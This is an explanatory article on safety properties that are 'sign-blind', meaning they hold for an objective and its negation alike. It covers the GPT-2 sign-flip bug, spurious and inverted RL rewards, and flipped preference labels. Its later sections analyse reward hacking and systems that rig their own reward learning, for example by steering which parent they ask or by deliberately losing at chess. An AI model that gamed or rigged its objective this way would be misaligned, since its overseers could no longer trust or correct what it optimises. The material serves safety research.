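# Safety properties that hold equally for a helpful objective and its negation

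## What it means for a safety property to ignore the objective

In AI safety research, a safety property is a precisely stated condition that a system must meet to count as safe in some respect, such as letting people switch it off or leaving most of its surroundings unchanged. Several proposed conditions do not restrict what the system is trying to achieve. A machine that works to cure patients can meet them, and so can an otherwise identical machine that works to harm patients or has no preference either way. Explaining why requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score.

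### Objective, policy and regret

An objective, or reward function, is a rule R that gives each outcome or course of action a number, which the system tries to make large. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the system chooses its actions. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of R over everything that could happen under π. In a task with many steps, J adds up the rewards from all of them, usually giving later ones slightly less weight. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

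Suppose a hospital robot brings medicine to a patient. Its designers score handing over the right drug at +10, waiting at 0, and handing over the wrong drug at −10. The optimal policy is to hand over the right drug every time, for a value of 10. A careless robot that hands over the right drug nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

Regret is how much less of the intended objective a policy achieves than the best available policy. The careless robot has a regret of 2. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a framework for comparing objectives, divides regret by the gap between the best and worst possible values, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and can be compared across tasks. The gap for the hospital robot is 20, so the careless robot's regret becomes 0.1. A robot that only waits has a regret of 0.5, and one that always hands over the wrong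 drug has a regret of 1. Regret is always measured by the intended objective, the one the designers want, whatever objective the machine really has.

### A slot for the objective

Many designs have a slot into which the designers put the objective, and a safety condition that they state somewhere else. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this ought to be standard practice: "safety specifications should be separate from task performance specifications". In their preferred formalism, a solution is

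π* = arg max J_r(π), over all policies π in Π_C.

Here r is the task reward and Π_C is the set of permitted policies, whose expected costs stay below limits that people choose. The costs measure harms, such as hitting somebody. Combining reward and harms into a single score would force the designer to guess how much weight to give the harms. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the system may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues add that a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

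The reward r does not appear in the definition of Π_C, so changing r leaves the set of permitted policies the same, and every solution still respects the limits. They do not discuss this consequence of portability. For example, a hospital robot with a rule against striking people and a reversed reward would still avoid hitting anyone, but it would hand over the wrong drug.

The rule could also forbid wrong drugs. The reversed robot would then choose between waiting, which it scores at 0, and giving the right drug, which it scores at −10, so it would wait. A constraint that forbids a specific harm therefore prevents that harm under either objective. But to make this robot give the right drug, the designers would also have to forbid waiting, and the constraints alone would then determine what it does.

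### Three changes to the slot

Negation replaces the objective R with −R, which ranks everything in the opposite order. A permutation reassigns R's numbers among the outcomes. A constant objective gives every outcome the same number. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls an objective trivial if all policies have the same value under it. Every constant objective is trivial in this sense, and so are a few others.

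For the hospital robot the changes come out as follows. The last column gives regret in points, always by the designers' own R.

| Objective in the slot | Right drug | Wait | Wrong drug | What a perfect optimiser does | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (intended) | +10 | 0 | −10 | Hands over the right drug | 0 |
| −R (inverse) | −10 | 0 | +10 | Hands over the wrong drug | 20 |
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything, since all actions tie | 0 to 20 |
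| R with "right drug" and "wait" swapped | 0 | +10 | −10 | Waits | 10 |

Negating R flips the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy for −R is always the worst one for R. A perfect optimiser of −R therefore reaches the maximum regret in any task where regret is possible, and a more competent optimiser gets closer to that maximum. With the constant objective, the robot's behaviour depends entirely on how the design breaks ties. A robot that waits by default does nothing, while one that picks at random hands over the wrong drug a third of the time. The robot with the permuted objective also waits, but it does so because waiting scores highest, so changing the default would not change its behaviour.

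In this example, −R also happens to be a permutation of R, because negation swaps +10 and −10. If the designers had scored the wrong drug at −100, negation would have created a reward of +100, which no permutation of the original scores could produce.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically and 1 means they rank them in exactly opposite order. A trivial objective is at distance 0.5 from any non-trivial one. In the hospital robot example, the formula also puts the permuted objective at 0.5 from R. Almost all objectives lie close to 0.5 from any given one, so the exact inverse is very unusual. This might suggest that hitting it by accident is too unlikely to worry about.

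But one misplaced minus sign in a program turns R into −R, so mistakes are not random draws from that space. −R can also be numerically close to R. If the designers had scored the drugs at +0.01 and −0.01, R and −R would differ by only 0.02 on any outcome and would still recommend opposite actions. Training can also produce an inversion without a coding error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful examples from one domain inverted the preferences of a reward model, a network that scores other systems' outputs, across seven domains outside its training data.

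Some designs learn their objective instead of being given one. For these, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines relabelling, which reshuffles the objectives that a learning process can arrive at and leaves the process "structurally the same". Negation is one such relabelling, which matters for whether a system can influence what it learns. A relabelling has to keep different objectives different, so replacing them all with one constant doesn't qualify.

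### Sign-blind properties

D(R) denotes a design D with R as its objective. A property is sign-blind if, whenever D(R) has it, D(−R) has it too. Negating R twice gives back R, so the converse also holds, and D(R) and D(−R) either both have the property or both lack it.

Any combination of sign-blind properties using "and", "or" and "not" is also sign-blind. Each property is true of D(R) exactly when it is true of D(−R), so no such combination can be true of one design and false of the other. A designer who proves twenty sign-blind guarantees for a system therefore learns nothing from them about whether its objective is R or −R. To rule out −R, at least one guarantee has to treat R and −R differently.

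Whether a property holds for both an objective R and its negation −R is a separate question from whether it holds for a constant objective. The property "the system prefers some outcome to some other outcome" holds for R and −R but fails for a constant objective. If a robot waits when all options tie, the property "the robot never hands over the wrong drug" holds for a perfect optimiser under R and under a constant objective, but fails under −R.

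*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can safely optimise a stand-in for the true objective. It calls a pair of objectives hackable if some change of policy raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other. An objective R and its negation −R are hackable whenever R is non-trivial, because every gain for one is a loss for the other. A constant objective is unhackable with respect to every objective, because its value never changes. Requiring only that a stand-in be unhackable therefore rules out the negation of a non-trivial true objective but allows a constant, which carries no information about the task.

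### Inner and outer flips

Not every design keeps its safety condition in a separate constraint. A common alternative subtracts a penalty from the task objective and trains the system on the total, R − λP, where P measures the unwanted behaviour and the positive number λ sets how much it counts. A sign error can then strike in two places. An inner flip negates the task objective and leaves the safety term intact:

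R − λP becomes −R − λP.

An outer flip negates the whole training signal, safety term included:

R − λP becomes −R + λP.

Suppose the hospital robot can either walk or rush down a crowded corridor, where P is 0 for walking and 1 for rushing, and λ is 4. The intended signal gives 10 for bringing the right drug at a walk and 6 for bringing it at a rush, so the robot walks. After an inner flip, the best score is 10, for the wrong drug at a walk. After an outer flip, which also turns the penalty for rushing into a bonus, the best score is 14, for the wrong drug at a rush.

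Sign-blindness concerns only the inner flip, which negates the task objective R and changes nothing else. A property that depends on a penalty term can hold for both R and −R but fail in an outer flip, which also reverses the penalty's sign. An outer flip is not always worse, because reversing a penalty that keeps a system's behaviour coherent may break the system in a way that anyone would notice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that affected both signs, but the resulting language model behaved as if after an inner flip. It pursued negative sentiment and still wrote natural language.

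### Why designers leave the objective out

Most of these properties ignore the objective by design. Researchers devised many of them for cases where the objective is wrong, on the view that nobody yet knows how to write down a fully right one. A guarantee that held only for a correct objective would fail when it was needed.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) presents corrigibility, roughly the absence of any incentive to resist shutdown or correction, as "a more agnostic, 'amoral' safety target" than the whole of human morality. The design ranks the task objective U last of five terms, below deference to people, a working off switch, truthfulness and low impact. The conditions that make the higher-ranked terms dominate mention U only through a bound B on its size. Since −U is the same size as U, it meets the same conditions, though Nayebi does not state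 this step. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent in the paper's one-round model, since some corrigible policies do harm on average and some beneficial policies are not corrigible.

How serious this is depends on how well people oversee the robot. If they watch it closely and can tell a wrong drug from a right one, a robot that reliably accepts correction gives them the chance to find the reversed sign and fix it. The same robot will keep handing over wrong drugs if nobody is checking, even though it would accept correction.

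### Safety and liveness

Program verification, the field that proves computer programs correct, uses "safety property" in a narrower sense, for a requirement that some bad thing never happens. It also defines a liveness property, which requires that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction precise. If a run of a program violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

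Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement "wait until you hand over the right drug" combines the safety property that the robot hands over no wrong drug before the right one with the liveness property that it eventually hands over the right one. A robot that waits forever satisfies only the safety property.

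Lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties* state that "Doing nothing easily fulfills a safety property". Lamport gives an example in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online course. Mutual exclusion requires that two processes never run certain stretches of code, called critical sections, at the same time. A program in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially meets this requirement. There are exceptions. Lamport points out that a requirement that something happen within a fixed time is formally a safety property, because a finite stretch of the run is enough to show that the deadline has passed. "The right drug within ten minutes" is therefore a safety property, and a robot that does nothing violates it.

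Adding a liveness property rules out idleness, a common failure under a constant objective, but it doesn't necessarily rule out pursuing the negated objective. For example, "the robot eventually hands over a drug" is a liveness property that perfect optimisers of R and −R both satisfy, the first with the right drug and the second with the wrong one.

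## Training runs in which the sign was reversed

In 2019 a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model on the negation of the intended objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the accident in a single paragraph. Few developers publish their bugs, so one case is a poor guide to how often signs get reversed. But the rest of the paper gives enough detail to work out what the error did to the objective, and why a term meant to keep the model well behaved made the result worse.

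### The GPT-2 sign error

The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The team wanted it to write cheerful continuations of passages from books. Each passage was 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the model added 24 more.

Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. OpenAI trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices. The model gives any continuation a score r, which is higher for text that labellers would be more likely to pick. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 over two million practice continuations to raise the score. When the code worked, labellers preferred the adjusted model's text to the original's 88% of the time. OpenAI also told the labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and not to pick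 it, even if its tone was cheerful.

A model that trains on r alone soon finds strings that score well and mean nothing. One such run, with an automatic sentiment score in place of the labellers, produced "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the passage, y the continuation, ρ the original model, π the model in training, and β the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over text that π writes is the KL divergence (KL) between the two models. It is zero when they give every continuation the same probability, and it grows as π concentrates on text that ρ would rarely write. On average, the model trains on r − β·KL. The penalty was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged only the mood of the text, and the team relied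 on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

A refactor, a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. GPT-2 began to train towards whatever the labellers liked least. Since they gave explicit text very low ratings, the model quickly learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, describes the result, as the paper does, as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Both accounts suggest that letting any labeller halt training, much as an Andon cord lets workers stop a Toyota production line, could have prevented it.

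### How the second error cancelled part of the first

Flipping two signs sounds worse than flipping one, but here the second flip undid half of the first. The possible combinations are:

| Error | Training signal | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | r − β·KL | Fluent, cheerful text |
| KL sign flipped | r + β·KL | Gibberish |
| Whole signal negated | −r + β·KL | Gibberish |
| Whole signal negated and KL sign flipped | −r − β·KL | Fluent text that labellers like least |

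Negating the whole signal is an outer flip, and it turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus. A rough estimate, not in the paper, shows how large this bonus can get. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁴ possible 24-token continuations, and the original model must give at least one of them a probability of 1 in 50,257²⁴ or less. A model that always wrote that continuation would have a KL of at least 24 × log 50,257, or about 260, which gives a bonus of at least about 130 points when β is 0.5. The team had scaled r to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on GPT-2's ordinary text, so mood would hardly matter next to this bonus, and the model would write nonsense.

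Flipping the KL sign as well gives −r − β·KL, the same signal an inner flip would have produced. The paper's statement that the bug "flipped the sign of the reward" makes sense only if "the reward" means the whole signal R. If the bug had instead negated r and the KL term separately, the result would have been −r + β·KL, and the output would have been gibberish.

OpenAI never published the faulty code. Jai's script for the video *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd* (2024) offers a plausible reconstruction, in which someone deleted a single minus sign from a quantity that the program used in two places. A simple formula with this behaviour, offered here only as an illustration, is

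s·(r − s·β·KL) = s·r − s²·β·KL.

When s = 1, the training signal is r − β·KL, as intended. When s = −1, it is −r − β·KL. The reward term, which reflects the labellers' preferences, changes sign, but the KL penalty does not, because it depends only on s².

### How far the explicit share rises

For a signal of this form, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* uses this formula to check its results. Replacing r with −r gives the best policy after the bug. As an invented example, suppose there are three kinds of continuation and β is 0.5.

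| Kind of text | Share in original model | Score r | Share after training on r | Share after training on −r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20% | +1 | 65.2% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 79% | 0 | 34.8% | 2.6% |
| Explicit | 1% | −4 | 0.00015% | 97.3% |

For the last column, the three weights are 0.20 × e⁻² ≈ 0.03, 0.79, and 0.01 × e⁸ ≈ 29.8. The third is 97% of the total, which is about 30.6. The score of −4 was meant to keep out explicit text, which the labelling instructions treated most strictly. Negating the score made it +4, which was the strongest incentive in training and four times the best reward in the intended objective.

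The KL penalty applies at full strength in the last column. The flipped policy has a KL of about 4.4 from the original, compared with 0.5 for the intended policy, but this is still well below the KL of 10 that the OpenAI team targeted when adjusting β in its sentiment experiments. More generally, confining a model to a class of text that makes up a share p of its normal output gives a KL of log(1/p), which is 4.6 for a share of 1%. A KL of 10 is enough to confine the model to text that it would normally write once in 22,000 attempts.

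A KL limit therefore rules out gibberish, but it still allows a lot of rare and harmful text that is fluent. In the terms of the previous section, "stays close to the original model" is sign-blind, because the limit refers only to π and ρ, whether the model is trained on r or −r. GPT-2 met the requirement to write natural language throughout the faulty run, which is why its text was offensive instead of meaningless.

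In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company deliberately reversed the sign of the toxicity term in their molecule-design software, turning a penalty into a reward. The software then favoured harmful compounds over medicines.

### Wrong rewards that still raised scores

A wrong training signal does not always produce wrong behaviour. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards that were uninformative or misleading about the right answer, and some of the models improved almost as much as with the proper reward.

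The standard method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has a program check each final answer and award 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Shao and colleagues used the training algorithm GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with their average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics and solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test before training. After 300 training steps, its score had risen by the following amounts.

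| Reward | Answers that score 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that match the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Answers that put something in the required box | 13.8 |

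Both versions of OLMo2-7B that Shao and colleagues tried stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only with the ground truth. Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect shrank on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the model's training data. The ground truth had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

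The random reward is close to a constant objective, and trivial in the earlier terminology, because every policy earns 0.5 on average whatever it answers. Training on it still changed the model a good deal. Shao and colleagues also tried a truly constant reward by setting the chance of a reward to zero. Every answer then received the same reward as the group average, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from and the model did not change. The random reward's effect must therefore come from how the algorithm and the model react to noise.

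The "incorrect" reward differs from the inverse of the ground-truth reward. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's most common answer is 14. The incorrect reward gives 1 to 14 and 0 to everything else, whereas the inverse would give 1 to everything except 12, including nonsense. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding 14 could help. Many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound and training reinforces it. The model also has to finish its solution and state an answer that the program can read to get the reward.

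Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested an inverted reward. They generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, so that no model could have seen them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length. Their proper reward ran from 0 to 1 according to how close the answer was, and their inverted reward was 1 minus that. GRPO subtracts the group average from every reward, so the 1 cancels, leaving exactly the negated objective. Performance rose steadily under the proper reward and collapsed rapidly under the inverted one. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly.

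This result limits what *Spurious Rewards* can show about reversed signs. Some models can improve when trained on rewards that are uninformative, or wrong but close to the truth, but the one direct test of −R in this line of work did serious damage. The damage also differed in kind from the GPT-2 case. How much harm a reversed objective does depends on what the intended objective ranked last. Almost any string of digits is a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, so a model can score well on the reversed reward without any skill. The OpenAI labellers ranked a specific kind of text last, and producing it takes a competent writer.

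### Why noise can improve a model

Researchers disagree about where the gains from random rewards come from. Shao and colleagues point to habits that the model acquired before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or higher. Simply making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, while the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

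In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in code under random rewards mainly to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move the probability of a token, commonly to within 20% of its old value. Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit is 0.68. Random updates can therefore carry the token past the lower limit, where the clipping term pushes its probability up, but never past the upper limit, where the term would push it down. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, and gets no such advantage. Over many updates, whatever the model already tended to do becomes more common.

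Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without clipping did not reproduce the gains over 650 steps, but they also reported that performance in such runs rose or fell depending on the random seed. With that much variation between seeds, a few runs on either side cannot settle the disagreement.

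Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards go to fewer mistakes. They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family: a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable. In their formula, the expected loss from random rewards in a group of G answers, n of them correct, is n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are. The formula can therefore explain why a strong model loses little from random rewards more easily than it can explain why the model gains.

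Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to memory. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that the test was in Qwen's training data. On a newer test, the figure for both models was zero. They also found that the chat format used in testing had lowered Qwen's starting score, and that much of the apparent improvement only recovered what the model could do without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying particular layers of the network involved in the switch from reasoning to recall.

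Memorised test questions cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, however, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained such gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from early in the next phase, which uses more mathematics and other curated text. Both versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, so any difference had to come from the models themselves. With answers from the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. The best run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the small average shows that most runs gained far less.

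In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The reward was equally uninformative in both conditions, so the instruction must have brought out a skill the model already had, which the random updates then happened to strengthen.

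All of these explanations attribute the improvement to something the model had before it was trained on the reward. Developers can therefore miss a faulty reward if they check only whether test scores rise. In the GPT-2 run, the reversed signal pushed the model in the same direction throughout training, so the model's earlier tendencies did not protect it.

### When only some labels are reversed

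A reversal can also affect only part of the training data. GRPO can cause this by itself when answers earn partial credit. Suppose four attempts at a programming task score 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, and only a score of 1 counts as solved. The group average is 0.1, so training makes the attempt that scored 0.4 more likely because it is above average, even though it failed. *CoRPO* (2025) calls this type of problem "sign inversion under ordinal rewards" and replaces the average with a different baseline.

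Human labels are a more common source of reversed signs. Annotators sometimes mark the worse response as the better one because they are tired, misread a response or click the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, swapped a controlled share of labels in two preference datasets and trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on the result. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other without training a separate reward model. Accuracy in the table below is the percentage of unaltered test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. The win rate is how often another AI model rated its writing above that of the same model before preference training, with ties counting as half.

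| Labels swapped | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 34.1 | 61.8 | 60.1 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 30.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 21.1 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 26.9 | 51.9 | 64.4 |

On HH_Golden, swapping one label in ten made the model write worse than it had before any preference training, even though it still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, the win rate stayed above 50% at every swap rate and recovered at the higher ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the sharper decline on HH_Golden to the larger gap in quality between its preferred and rejected responses. Raising the swap rate on UltraFeedback from 20% to 40% also lowered ranking accuracy in larger models, from 73.9% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.4% to 62.1% for Mistral-7B.

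Swapping labels at random would be a milder fault than these figures suggest. Let p be the probability that people really prefer the first response, and ε the probability that the label gets swapped. The probability that the label favours the first response is then

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

With 40% of labels swapped at random, the preference in the data is a fifth as strong as the real one but still in the right direction. At 50% it vanishes, as with a constant objective, and beyond that it reverses. Xu and colleagues instead swapped labels using a rule based on features of each pair, such as response length, so some kinds of pair had nearly all their labels reversed and others had none. On HH_Golden the accuracy stayed within four points of the share of labels left intact. We would expect this if the model had learned the right preference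 for some kinds of pair and the opposite preference for the rest, but the paper does not break the errors down in a way that would confirm it.

To fix this, they estimate ε for every pair while training the language model. Pairs with an estimate near 0.5 have almost no influence. Above 0.5, the training direction reverses, so the method treats the rejected response as the preferred one. With 40% of the HH_Golden labels swapped, the method kept accuracy at 98.8% and the win rate at 78.6%.

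The method's formula implies a limit that Xu and colleagues do not discuss. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves p̃ unchanged, so the labels alone are not enough to tell people whose answers rarely get swapped from people with the opposite preferences whose answers nearly always do. The proof that the estimates of ε converge assumes that the model of people's preferences is already accurate. In practice, the method starts by fitting ε early in training, when networks tend to learn the general pattern in the data before its exceptions. With 20% of the HH_Golden labels swapped, this warm-up raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to between 97% and 99%. But if a bug swapped every label, the general pattern would be reversed, and the method would fit the reversed preferences instead of the real ones.

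## Learning an objective without being able to influence it

A language model trained on a fixed set of preference labels cannot change those labels, even if many are wrong. But a system that acts on its objective while still learning it can often influence the feedback it learns from. If it asks people what they want and then earns reward for providing it, it can earn more by steering them towards an answer that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues, who introduced the idea of relabelling, defined two conditions on a learning process that limit this kind of steering. A system can satisfy both conditions even if it learns what people want and then does the opposite.

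### A child choosing a career

Their example is a child who does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker objective, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields 10 points, while the doctor objective, R_D, yields only 1. The child asks one parent, gets a definite answer and permanently adopts the matching objective. The child knows how this process works and wants as many points as possible from whichever objective it adopts.

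Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases.

| What the child believes | If it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | Even odds | Even odds | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Yes | No |
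| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | No | No |

In the last case the child already knows both answers, so it chooses its own objective by choosing whom to ask. Banking pays more, so it asks the mother. When all four combinations are equally likely, the child's choice of parent cannot change the odds of either answer, but it can still change the answer itself, because the parents may disagree.

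### The two definitions

A history h is the complete record of what a system did and observed. A reward-learning process ρ takes a history and gives each candidate objective R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). An environment μ determines how likely each observation is after any sequence of actions. The system starts with a probability distribution ξ over the environments it could be in.

A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to objectives from the environment alone, such that for every objective and every complete history

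P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the system is in. Such a rule exists when the parents agree, because η assigns R_B to the world where both say banker and R_D to the world where both say doctor.

No such rule exists when all four combinations are equally likely. In one combination, the mother says banker and the father says doctor. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of R_B while that combination is still possible, so η must assign R_B probability 1 there. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", η must assign R_D probability 1 there by the same argument, which contradicts the first requirement.

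Unriggability is a condition on averages. After a history h, the expected objective is the average of the candidate objectives, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

A process is unriggable if, from any point on, the average of e(h) over the histories that could follow is the same for every policy. With four equally likely combinations, the average is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks.

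The expected objective is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post introducing the paper, illustrates this with an objective that depends on how a coin has landed. If the system looks at the coin, it goes from even odds to certainty, but it is equally likely to see heads or tails, so the expected objective stays the same on average. If it turns the coin to show heads, the expected objective becomes the one for heads, which violates the condition. An unriggable process therefore lets a system choose how much it learns, but not the direction in which it expects its objective to move.

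### Why one property implies the other

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. A system's actions affect which evidence it sees, but the average of its later beliefs about the environment, weighted by how likely it is to reach each of them, always equals its present belief. An uninfluenceable process works out the probabilities of objectives from those beliefs alone, so they too average to their present values:

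Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) · P(R | η, μ).

The policy π does not appear on the right, so it makes no difference to the average.

The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected objective after every history, and therefore the same best policy. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments, and its objectives can look strange. For the child with four equally likely combinations, they give this rule:

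| Mother's and father's answers | Objective in the uninfluenceable counterpart |
|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 1½R_B − ½R_D |
| Doctor, doctor | 1½R_D − ½R_B |
| One of each | ½R_B + ½R_D |

If the mother says banker, the first and third rows are equally likely and average to R_B, as in the original process. But in the world where both parents favour banking, the objective also contains a negated copy of R_D, which neither parent asked for. The equivalence is algebraic and does not recover anything the parents want.

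Processes that are unriggable but influenceable are also fragile. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she will say banker. Asking her now guarantees R_B, while asking the father still gives even odds, so the child can rig the result. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the child would have learned the father's answer too, and the choice of parent would still make no difference.

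### Relabelling the objectives

A relabelling σ turns each objective R into another objective, σ(R). It must keep different objectives different and be affine, which means that it turns a weighted average of objectives into the same weighted average of their relabelled versions. The relabelled process σ∘ρ learns from the same evidence as ρ, but outputs σ(R) wherever ρ outputs R. Armstrong and colleagues show that if ρ is unriggable, so is σ∘ρ. Averaging the relabelled objectives gives the same result as relabelling the average of the original objectives, so a policy that cannot change the original average cannot change the relabelled one.

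Negation is affine, since −(½R_B + ½R_D) = ½(−R_B) + ½(−R_D). So if a child who asks a parent and pursues the answer has an unriggable process, a child who asks and pursues the negation of the answer does too. The same is true if σ swaps the scores of two outcomes in every objective, as in the hospital robot's permuted objective.

For uninfluenceability the result is stronger, though Armstrong and colleagues do not state it. It follows from their definition in one step. Let σ∘η be the rule that gives σ(R) in every environment where η gives R. Then

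P(R | h, σ∘ρ) = Σ_{R′: σ(R′)=R} P(R′ | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | σ∘η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ),

so σ∘ρ is uninfluenceable too. This argument never uses the requirement that σ be affine, or that it keep different objectives different. Uninfluenceability therefore survives negating every objective, permuting the objectives in any way, or replacing them all with 0.

Replacing every objective with 0 can even make a failing process pass the test. The child who knows that its parents disagree can rig its objective, but not if both answers lead to the same constant objective. The process is then uninfluenceable because the child no longer learns anything from it.

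A permutation of the objectives can destroy unriggability if it is not affine. Suppose the child can ask its mother, who is equally likely to say either career, or ask nobody and adopt the compromise C = ½R_B + ½R_D, which is worth 5.5 points. The expected objective is C either way, so the process is unriggable. Now let σ swap C and R_B and leave R_D unchanged. Asking nobody then gives R_B, worth 10 points, while asking the mother gives C or R_D with equal probability, worth 3.25 on average. The child can therefore push its expected objective towards banking by asking nobody.

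This can happen only because the original process was influenceable. Negating every objective, the error of most interest here, never has this effect.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Uninfluenceability prevents a system from reversing its own objective. Armstrong and colleagues describe a system that is about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its side. On heads it plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. On tails it plays black, and its objective is 1 minus white's, so it gets 1 point if white does not win. Before the toss, the system can swap the two objectives without swapping the sides.

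Each objective has a probability of ½ whether or not the system takes this action, so the process is unriggable. The system will still take it, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. In doing so, it gives itself the reverse of the objective the designers intended.

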